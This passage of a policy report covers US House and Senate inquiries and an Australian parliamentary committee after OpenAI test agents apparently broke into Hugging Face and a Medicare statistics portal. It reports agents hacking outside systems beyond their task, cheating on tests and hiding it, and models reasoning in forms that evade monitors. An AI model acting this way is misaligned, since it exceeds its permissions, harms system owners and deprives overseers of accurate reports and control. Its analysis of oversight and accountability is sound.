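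The ten asked House leaders to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they argued Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting". They noted that OpenAI had been unaware for roughly a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. "Self-selected" fits that summer's disclosures, since each company had decided for itself where to look and what to report.

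One bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit to independent security audits, but Business Standard reported in August that it and other proposals had not moved forward. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who signed Beyer's letter, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. On 23 September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until federal testing and oversight were in place.

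Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that by then OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting. This makes it hard to blame the delay on industry opposition alone. President Trump had said lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", and in the week of Beyer's letter he called fears about AI a "hoax".

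The timing was also poor, because the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. Mother Jones had reported days earlier that most AI bills had never reached a vote in committee. Any bill not enacted before Congress's term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The House from January 2027

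Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports the party's largest House majority since 1992. Jeffries, one of the two recipients of Beyer's letter, is the Speaker-designate. From 3 January, Democrats will chair the committees and hold subpoena power. The Senate's investigation of OpenAI illustrates the legal limits of that power.

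Robert Garcia of California, the presumptive chairman of the House Oversight Committee, has announced priorities that are mostly unrelated to AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Epstein Files Handling Faces Threat of Public Hearings* (2026), he intends to begin with public hearings on the Jeffrey Epstein files and also plans to examine the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures and abuses by immigration authorities. Punchbowl News, quoted in Common Dreams' *Incoming House Oversight Chair Has Two Words for 'Trump Crime Family'*, predicted that the technology executives closest to the president would be early targets and that Democrats would "also want to grill" Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Garcia has not committed to either.

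Other technology subjects also compete with AI safety for committee time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they will investigate, under headings ranging from data centres to surveillance. In the newest entry on 24 November, Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

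Casar is the most likely to pursue the escapes. *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* (Barrientos, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Casar still wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. If he keeps his seat on the Oversight Committee, he will be in its majority, though he will need the chairman's support. Ramirez could become chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee if she remains its senior Democrat.

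A committee that took up the August questions would do well to rewrite them, because a subpoena for documents can obtain only existing records, such as an alert ticket, a task prompt or an executive's reply to a worried employee. If nobody has compiled a count of incidents, the committee would have to request the underlying reports and count the incidents itself. Those records would also have to still exist in 2027. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded last summer that OpenAI preserve every record of the Hugging Face incident, and House Democrats may end up relying on that demand.

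Passing new legislation will remain difficult. Barrientos, citing Politico, says that Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who also signed the September letter, are preparing a bill that would set minimum safety standards and let the government intervene when a model fails its tests. Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) notes that Trump has vowed to use his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. With 258 seats, Democrats would need at least 32 Republicans, and only three signed Beyer's letter.

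## The US Senate subcommittee's investigation of OpenAI

On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in with a six-page letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Unlike Greg Casar and his fellow House Democrats, Hawley chairs a panel, the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, which is part of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. His letter asked 16 questions, requested a long list of documents and set a deadline of 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026) reported the news in *Scoop* the next morning.

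### What Hawley asked for

According to MeriTalk's summary of the letter, Hawley asked OpenAI to describe its test environment, explain how the agents reached the internet and identify every model involved. He wanted a timestamped timeline of the agents' anomalous behaviour and the company's efforts to contain and repair the damage. He also asked why evaluations continued after earlier signs of trouble, why the outside reviewers received limited access, and what happened in the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he requested an account of every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents compromised a test environment or an outside system.

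The documents included internal policies, training materials, source code, logs, staff communications, incident records and OpenAI's agreements with its outside reviewers. House members had complained about the terms of the review by METR and Redwood Research, and the agreements could settle that dispute by showing who had set them. Source code was a weaker choice because it would reveal little about why people let a test continue. It is also among the most valuable things a software company owns, so asking for it gives OpenAI its best reason to object.

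### The charge that OpenAI carried on regardless

Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI kept testing even though it knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior", which he called reckless. He cited the METR assessment, but it cannot support the claim about what OpenAI knew, because it did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. He acknowledged the assessment's limits and treated them as a reason to investigate further.

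The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that OpenAI's own technical report is better evidence. By the company's account, some of its employees had seen signs of trouble in late May and again on 27 June, but OpenAI continued testing and resumed cyber evaluations within days of the 5 July incident.

In law, recklessness usually means somebody knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. OpenAI says neither the staff who saw the activity in May nor the leaders who responded in July understood its significance. If so, the company may have been careless about passing warnings upward without anyone knowingly taking such a risk. The July restart is Hawley's best evidence of recklessness, because responders had by then found signs of an administrator-level compromise. But they had also blocked the route and rebuilt the service, so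 whoever approved the restart could have believed the problem was fixed. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* paraphrases the letter as describing weeks in which OpenAI did not intervene, and omits this repair.

The public record therefore supports a charge of poor judgement more firmly than one of recklessness. To prove recklessness, Hawley would need to know who authorised the restart and what that person had read beforehand. The staff communications he requested are the most likely source of that information.

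Hawley also charged that OpenAI "redacted many important details". CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* quotes the charge in a short form that appears to concern the whole incident. MeriTalk's longer quotation singles out details about the "primary model involved in the attack", the research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, but it includes the words "among other things", so Hawley did not limit his complaint to that model. He wrote that this model was involved in 95% of the attack activity and that the reviewers had been unable to query it. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason to keep an unreleased model's design private, but how it trained the model to persist may help explain why agents kept going after they recognised that they were exceeding their task.

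OpenAI did not respond to either charge directly. In a statement reported by ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), its spokesperson Nate Evans called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports much the same statement. Citing the published report is a poor answer to a senator who complains that it omits important details. The Next Web notes that on the day Hawley signed his letter, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. The company could sincerely want such a rule for future incidents and still prefer to keep its records of this one private.

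### Letters from Blumenthal and Van Hollen

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman on 9 September, with seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. In the letter, published by his office, he said researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access. If they are right, this was a further warning before the July attack, and somebody at OpenAI had understood it well enough to act. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every website the agents had used in this way and explain why it had not disclosed them. CNA reports that the agents had used more than ten others.

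Blumenthal also asked when OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any recommendations from the committee, which advises its board.

His remaining concern was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September and had itself described as "less monitorable". He asked what OpenAI had done to find out whether technical changes in Astra would affect the record of its agents' actions and reasoning. This matters to Congress because METR relied on agents' written reasoning to work out the purpose of the Hugging Face attack, and investigators of a future incident may have less of it to read.

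ABC News reports that on 10 September Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. Those agencies have technical staff that a Senate office lacks, but the Senate would depend on the executive branch to pass on what the agencies learned. Both senators belonged to the minority party and could only request the information, and neither is known to have received an answer.

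### The hearing of 30 September

The official page for the hearing, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), gives its full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists five witnesses, all of whom testified under oath:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models
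- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but private meetings are no substitute for testimony, because members who don't attend do not hear the answers and the public has no transcript.

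No witness from OpenAI testified, so nobody could tell the senators who had approved the July restart. Painter came closest to an answer because METR had examined the agents' transcripts. He told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what researchers had observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also repeated METR's finding that the break-in grew out of the agents' effort to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But METR had not reviewed OpenAI's response, so he could not say what the company's managers knew.

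Painter warned that a company might miss such behaviour because agents now work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He urged the government and the companies to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work, and several senators agreed. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public.

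Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require evaluations throughout development and the preservation of models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far models were from communicating in a form people could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in something other than plain English the year before. This gave some support to Blumenthal's concern about Astra, although it involved an earlier model.

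The other two technical witnesses discussed subjects less closely related to the break-in. In his opening statement, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then supervise the work much as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by the AI systems themselves. Gaudette described an attack in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed a human attacker towards a water utility's industrial network and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Since this was a case of a person misusing AI, senators can learn little from it about a model that leaves its test environment on its own.

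### Who should pay

Hawley repeatedly raised liability, comparing AI agents to other products and arguing that a company that builds one recklessly should pay for the damage it does. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

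Ohm replied that some law already exists. A victim could sue under state rules on negligence or defective products, and federal and state authorities can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because many offences require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human defendants in mind. He recommended strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that the developer pays whether or not it was at fault.

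Under Hawley's standard, a court would have to decide whether a developer had been reckless, so a case could depend on alert logs and staff messages. Under Ohm's strict liability rule, the victim would not need that evidence, because the developer's state of mind would be irrelevant. But the rule might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody and affected a company that may not count as critical infrastructure.

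Senators disagreed on what to do next. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, both Republicans, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound. He urged support for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. The act would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), published by the senator's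 office.

### After the deadline

It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Hawley by 1 October or whether he followed up with a subpoena. Mother Jones had predicted that the company was unlikely to comply, given how it had treated the House members. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote on 18 November to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, to ask for security standards for autonomous agents.

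Hawley's letter was only a request, so OpenAI broke no law if it did not answer. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body with technical staff and the authority to demand documents. Hawley's subcommittee lacks the technical staff but has a way to obtain that authority.

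### Who can issue a subpoena, and who enforces it

The Senate's standing rules give subpoena power to every standing committee and its subcommittees, and each committee decides who may use it. In recent Congresses, the Homeland Security committee's rules have let a subcommittee chairman issue a subpoena if the senior minority member approves or does not object within a short period. If that member objects, the subcommittee votes. The full committee's leaders receive notice before a subpoena is issued. The easiest way for Hawley to issue one is therefore to get the approval of Kim, who said at the hearing that voluntary commitments were not enough. Hawley would then not need the votes of Republican colleagues who are wary of regulation.

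OpenAI would have trouble getting a court to block the subpoena in advance. In Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection for legislative work shields members of Congress from such suits. The company would have to comply, negotiate, or refuse and defend its refusal later. If it refused, Hawley would need the full Senate to act, which it could do in three ways.

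The first is a criminal referral. The Senate votes to certify the refusal to the US attorney in Washington, and a conviction carries a fine and up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Senate unanimously referred Ralph de la Torre, the chief executive of the hospital company Steward Health Care, who had ignored a subpoena to testify. A prosecution would punish the refusal but might not produce the documents. The Justice Department, which now answers to a president who opposes regulating the AI industry, also claims the right to decline these cases.

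A civil action is better suited to obtaining records. A 1978 law allows the Senate, without the Justice Department's approval, to direct its own lawyers to ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. A company that defies the court's order is in contempt of court. The closest precedent comes from the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which has the same parent committee. In October 2015 it subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records of how the company screened adult advertisements. He refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August. An appeals court later vacated the rulings because the inquiry had ended, but by then the subcommittee had obtained documents and published its report.

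The Senate can also punish contempt itself by sending its sergeant-at-arms to arrest the person, trying them in the chamber and keeping them in custody. The Supreme Court has upheld this power, but neither the Senate nor the House has used it since the 1930s, and a company's lawyers would probably not take the threat seriously.

### The requirement of a legislative purpose

The Constitution does not mention a congressional power to investigate, but the Supreme Court recognised one in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927). The Senate had arrested Mally Daugherty, a banker, for ignoring its subpoenas during an inquiry into his brother's conduct as attorney general. The Court ruled that a legislature needs information to legislate well and may compel private individuals to supply it. It presumed that the inquiry had a legislative purpose because Congress could pass laws on the subject.

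Watkins v. United States (1957) limited Congress's power to investigate. John Watkins, a union organiser, answered a House committee's questions about his own dealings with Communists but refused to name people he believed had left the movement. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its subject. It added that Congress has no power to expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure, or to act as a court. In Trump v. Mazars (2020), which concerned House subpoenas for President Trump's financial records, the Court repeated that a subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose. It also set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers, which would not help OpenAI.

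Hawley could probably meet this requirement. He is sponsoring one bill on testing advanced AI and planning another on liability, and courts seldom question whether a stated purpose hides a political motive. But his letter calls OpenAI reckless before the investigation has begun, and the company's lawyers could quote it to argue that he is starting a trial. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urges the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. An inquiry framed that way would be easier to defend in court.

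OpenAI would have a more promising case if it challenged the subcommittee's remit. In United States v. Rumely (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a witness because a House committee authorised to study lobbying had asked him about book sales. OpenAI could argue that a subcommittee on disaster management has no authority to demand a software company's internal messages. Hawley would reply that an AI attack on banks or hospitals would be a disaster, and he asked in his letter what would happen if agents hacked into critical infrastructure. He could avoid the argument by having the full committee issue the subpoena, if its chairman, Rand Paul, agreed.

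### Trade secrets and pending lawsuits

A company has no general right to withhold trade secrets from Congress. In Exxon v. FTC (1978), a federal appeals court said judges must presume that committees will handle confidential business information responsibly. Whether a company can withhold communications with its lawyers is less settled. Committees have long claimed the right to decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege, but the Supreme Court remarked in Mazars that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to retain that privilege.

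Companies have reason to worry about sharing secrets with a committee, because they usually cannot sue a senator who reveals one in the course of legislative work. Under its rules, the Senate can expel a member who discloses a committee's confidential business, but that would not make the information secret again. Committees and companies therefore often negotiate how documents are shared. Staff may read a document at the company's offices, or the committee may receive it in closed session.

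Pending litigation is a weaker excuse for refusing to answer the subcommittee. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the break-in violated the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction instead of damages, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The oil magnate Harry Sinclair once refused to answer a Senate committee because the same matters were before the courts. In Sinclair v. United States (1929), the Supreme Court held that Congress may demand information for its own purposes even if it might also be useful in a lawsuit.

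As a corporation, OpenAI could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, which belongs only to individuals. Altman could invoke it if he had grounds to fear prosecution. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime".

### What would happen to the incident log

Hawley could reduce his requests to one item, the unredacted log of how OpenAI handled the incident between 26 June and 20 July. It would contain the alerts, what staff wrote about them, and who decided to continue or stop the test. He could easily explain its relevance to his liability bill, because he would be asking Congress to define reckless design and the log would show how a company had weighed an actual warning. That explanation would also answer the objection that succeeded in Watkins.

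OpenAI could object that the log reveals how the research model works, contains stolen passwords and includes notes by its lawyers. The subcommittee could let the company mask the passwords and most of the technical details, and could negotiate over the lawyers' notes. These objections would not justify removing the entries that bear on the charge of recklessness, which are the times of the alerts and the job titles of the people who read them. The California lawsuit would not justify withholding those entries either, though OpenAI might reasonably ask for a closed session to keep the plaintiffs from reading the log first.

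If OpenAI still refused, Hawley would need a majority vote in the Senate and then a court order. The Backpage case took ten months from subpoena to court order, so a subpoena issued in December 2026 might lead to an order around October 2027. Hawley will have lost his chairmanship by then, because Democrats take control of the Senate in January. The subpoena could survive the change because the Senate is a continuing body, as the Supreme Court observed in McGrain, whereas House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. Kim would be the natural successor as chairman. Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, could also take up the inquiry there, and that subcommittee's remit clearly extends beyond disasters.

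## The Australian committee and the Medicare portal breach

Sam Altman also declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October, six days after the Senate hearing in Washington. This time, OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney in his place to answer questions about an agent that had broken into a government website in June. The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregated figures from Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had not noticed the intrusion.

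### From the breach to the announcement

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and then turned to the Medicare portal. It entered the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

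OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its records of past training and test runs.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
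| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
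| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York |

OpenAI reported the incident 83 days after it happened. The calendar dates, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart because the first is in American time and the second in Australian time. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The second delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI then knew of a working way into a government server and the server's owner did not.

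The government was also slow. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and it was nine days before it led anyone to tell the Prime Minister's office. On 18 September one of Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI might publish first. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Albanese called OpenAI's delay unacceptable, but according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

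Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in California in early September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* puts the meeting about a week before the notification. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then, though it is unclear whether Altman had.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company later told the press the agent had also accessed aggregate health statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials,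 deleted anything, or kept access to the server.

Albanese gave much the same account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). He said the agent had accessed public and non-public files, that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and that investigators did not believe it had reached personal information. Marles went further. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him as saying that the system "has not been in any way compromised". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, since most security staff would call a server compromised if an outsider could run instructions on it and write files to it. Marles's description of the impact as relatively minor is easier to defend.

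Ministers named three other sites that OpenAI's agents had visited, those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, Victoria's health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles described these visits as apparently "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. However, the timeline based on the government's papers includes the failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. Information Age reported that the total had reached at least five federal and state websites by the time of the hearing. The fifth was probably a New South Wales government system that OpenAI had reported the week before.

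This agent was doing research on the internet, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it presumably had permission to be online. It got past a control that belonged to the Australian government.

### The hearing in Sydney

Both houses of the Australian parliament resolved to set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), five weeks before the public heard of the breach. The opposition had proposed the committee, according to Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee*. It had 12 members from the government, the opposition and the independents, and Jo Briskey of the governing Labor Party chaired it. Its subject was AI in general, so the four days of hearings that week also covered copyright, banks and data centres.

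Kwon opened with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI "should have handled our responsibilities better". Much of what followed was already known, as the table shows.

| Subject | Public before 6 October | What Kwon told the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | A blog post of 29 September | He repeated it in person |
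| Reason for the delay | OpenAI was checking the facts | The same, and staff had seen the breach as a technical matter |
| Detection | Government systems had missed the breach | It might never have come to light without OpenAI's email |
| Review of records | About 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over US$500,000 a day | The review goes back to November 2025 |
| Other Australian cases | Ministers had named three other sites | OpenAI had found none beyond those already public |
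| Monitoring | Apparently nothing specific | OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests |
| Computing power spent on alignment | Apparently no figure | A "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total |

OpenAI had already attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", in a statement quoted by ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave the committee the same reason. A company does need to confirm a break-in before it alarms a government, but it can say that it is still checking. Kwon accepted this and said OpenAI would now notify the affected party even if it had only partial information.

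He gave a second reason when members asked why OpenAI had not gone to ministers. He told them that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster. This explains why ministers heard nothing, but not why a company with staff in Australia wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Two days after the hearing, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) recounts. Members therefore had no chance to ask Kwon whether anyone senior had read it before it was sent.

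In his most useful answer, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Members could have guessed this, since Services Australia had missed the breach for 83 days, but the company had now confirmed that Australia's knowledge of it had depended on OpenAI's decision to report it. That is a strong argument for making such reports compulsory.

Kwon also said that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about the more recent hack within 48 hours. If he is right, the monitoring shortens the longer part of the Medicare delay, the weeks before OpenAI knew, but it did not prevent the intrusion in New South Wales. An alarm had also gone off at OpenAI on 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, and staff let the test continue.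 The committee would need to know who receives the new alarms and whether that person must stop the test.

Information Age's account of the hearing says OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, but does not attribute the figure to Kwon, who may not have been its source. In July OpenAI had spoken of Hugging Face, four accounts on other services and "a few" more. The new figure is the number of organisations notified, some of which may not have suffered a break-in. A breakdown by date, country and severity would have given the committee far more information and partly answered the House Democrats who had asked for a count in August.

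Press accounts of the hearing record no answer on who at OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August or who decided to wait. Some questions were gentler. Towards the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP who had co-signed the statement welcoming the committee, asked Kwon for a 60-second pitch on the benefits of AI.

### Checking Anthropic's answer

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified to the committee by video link the same day. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no unauthorised activity by its models on Australian government systems.

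Orr's answer is consistent with the search of about 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had described in September. But the company's July search had missed a break-in because it left out the relevant runs, so the committee could have asked which runs the larger search left out, and why. It could also have asked whether any of the organisations Anthropic's models had broken into was Australian, since Anthropic has not named them and Orr's quoted answer concerned only government systems.

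Members could not read the transcripts themselves, and Anthropic had used its own model, Claude, to review the suspicious ones. A technical body such as Australia's AI Safety Institute could test that method by planting invented break-ins among real transcripts. Orr's assurance would deserve considerable trust if the search found 195 of 200 planted break-ins, but very little if it found 120.

Anthropic could also give the government the network addresses from which its tests had run, so that agencies could check their own logs without relying on the company's search. Services Australia did something similar in September, when it went through its logs to see whether OpenAI's agent had done more than the email described. This check would fail if an agency had deleted its logs, or if an agent had connected through somebody else's computer, as OpenAI's agents did to get into Hugging Face.

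Orr added that Anthropic would report any such incident to the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Straits Times interpreted this as a dig at OpenAI. Anthropic had told two of its victims within about three days of finding the July cases, which gives the promise some support.

### Whom the committee could compel

An Australian joint committee gets its powers from the resolution that creates it, which normally lets it call witnesses and require documents. The committee cannot punish anyone who refuses, so it would have to report the refusal to the House of Representatives or the Senate, which could treat it as contempt under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. The Act limits contempt to conduct that improperly interferes, or is intended or likely to improperly interfere, with the work of a house, its committees or its members.

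The penalties are up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for an individual and A$25,000 for a company. OpenAI was spending the equivalent of A$717,000 a day on its review of records, so the largest possible fine would have paid for about 50 minutes of it. Prison is a more serious threat, but the House has used it only once, in 1955, when it jailed a newspaper owner, Raymond Fitzpatrick, and a journalist, Frank Browne, for trying to intimidate a member.

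Neither penalty has much practical effect on someone who stays abroad, so Altman could decline the invitation without legal risk. The committee could have summoned OpenAI's staff in Australia, but they may have had no access to training logs or to messages between executives in California. While Kwon was in Sydney, the committee could in principle have ordered him to produce documents, but it does not appear to have tried. If it had, the next American executive would probably have appeared by video, as Anthropic's two witnesses did.

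The Act also bars courts from using evidence given to a committee to establish a company's liability, so Kwon could admit failings without giving a prosecutor or plaintiff material to use. This may have made him more candid, although OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post, which has no such protection.

A committee summons would apply to more of the relevant staff and documents if developers trained their models in Australia. Information Age reports that government security agencies wanted Australia to allow local training so that the government could gain "access and influence". Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee in writing that Australia would first need to change its copyright law, a change that the country's artists and publishers oppose.

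### The police, the review and the tabled papers

When he announced the breach, Albanese said a taskforce would advise urgently on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. According to HeadTopics, the police told the committee that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. They were responding to a question on notice, which a witness answers in writing after a hearing.

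HeadTopics also states that the agent broke no current law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources told Australia's ABC in September that they thought an offence was unlikely. They may be right, since computer crimes usually require intent and it is hard to say whose intent would count here. But no police investigation tested this, and the government has not published the legal advice it received.

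The taskforce's work fed into a "rapid review" by the Prime Minister's department and five other bodies, including Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was at issue. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the findings, so members of parliament did not know what the review had concluded about OpenAI or Services Australia.

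They learned more after Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, made an ordinary parliamentary request for the government's correspondence, which Gallagher tabled on 23 November. The day-by-day timeline is based on these papers. They include a text message of 19 September in which a representative of the minister's office suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The papers show in detail how Australian officials handled the breach after the email arrived. OpenAI's internal messages from the preceding four weeks would show why it waited, which is the more important question, but the government does not have them, so a minister cannot table them.

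The release came at almost the same time as the committee's final report, so it was of limited use to members, who had no opportunity to question Kwon or McDonald about what the messages revealed. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported the final report's publication on 24 November.

### The plan for compulsory reports

The committee sent Albanese early recommendations on 12 October, before its final report and six days after hearing from Kwon. Its letter called for mandatory safety requirements. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference. In November the government said its plans were aligned with the committee's early advice. This alignment would be weaker evidence of parliament's influence if ministers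 had seen the advice before the committee sent it.

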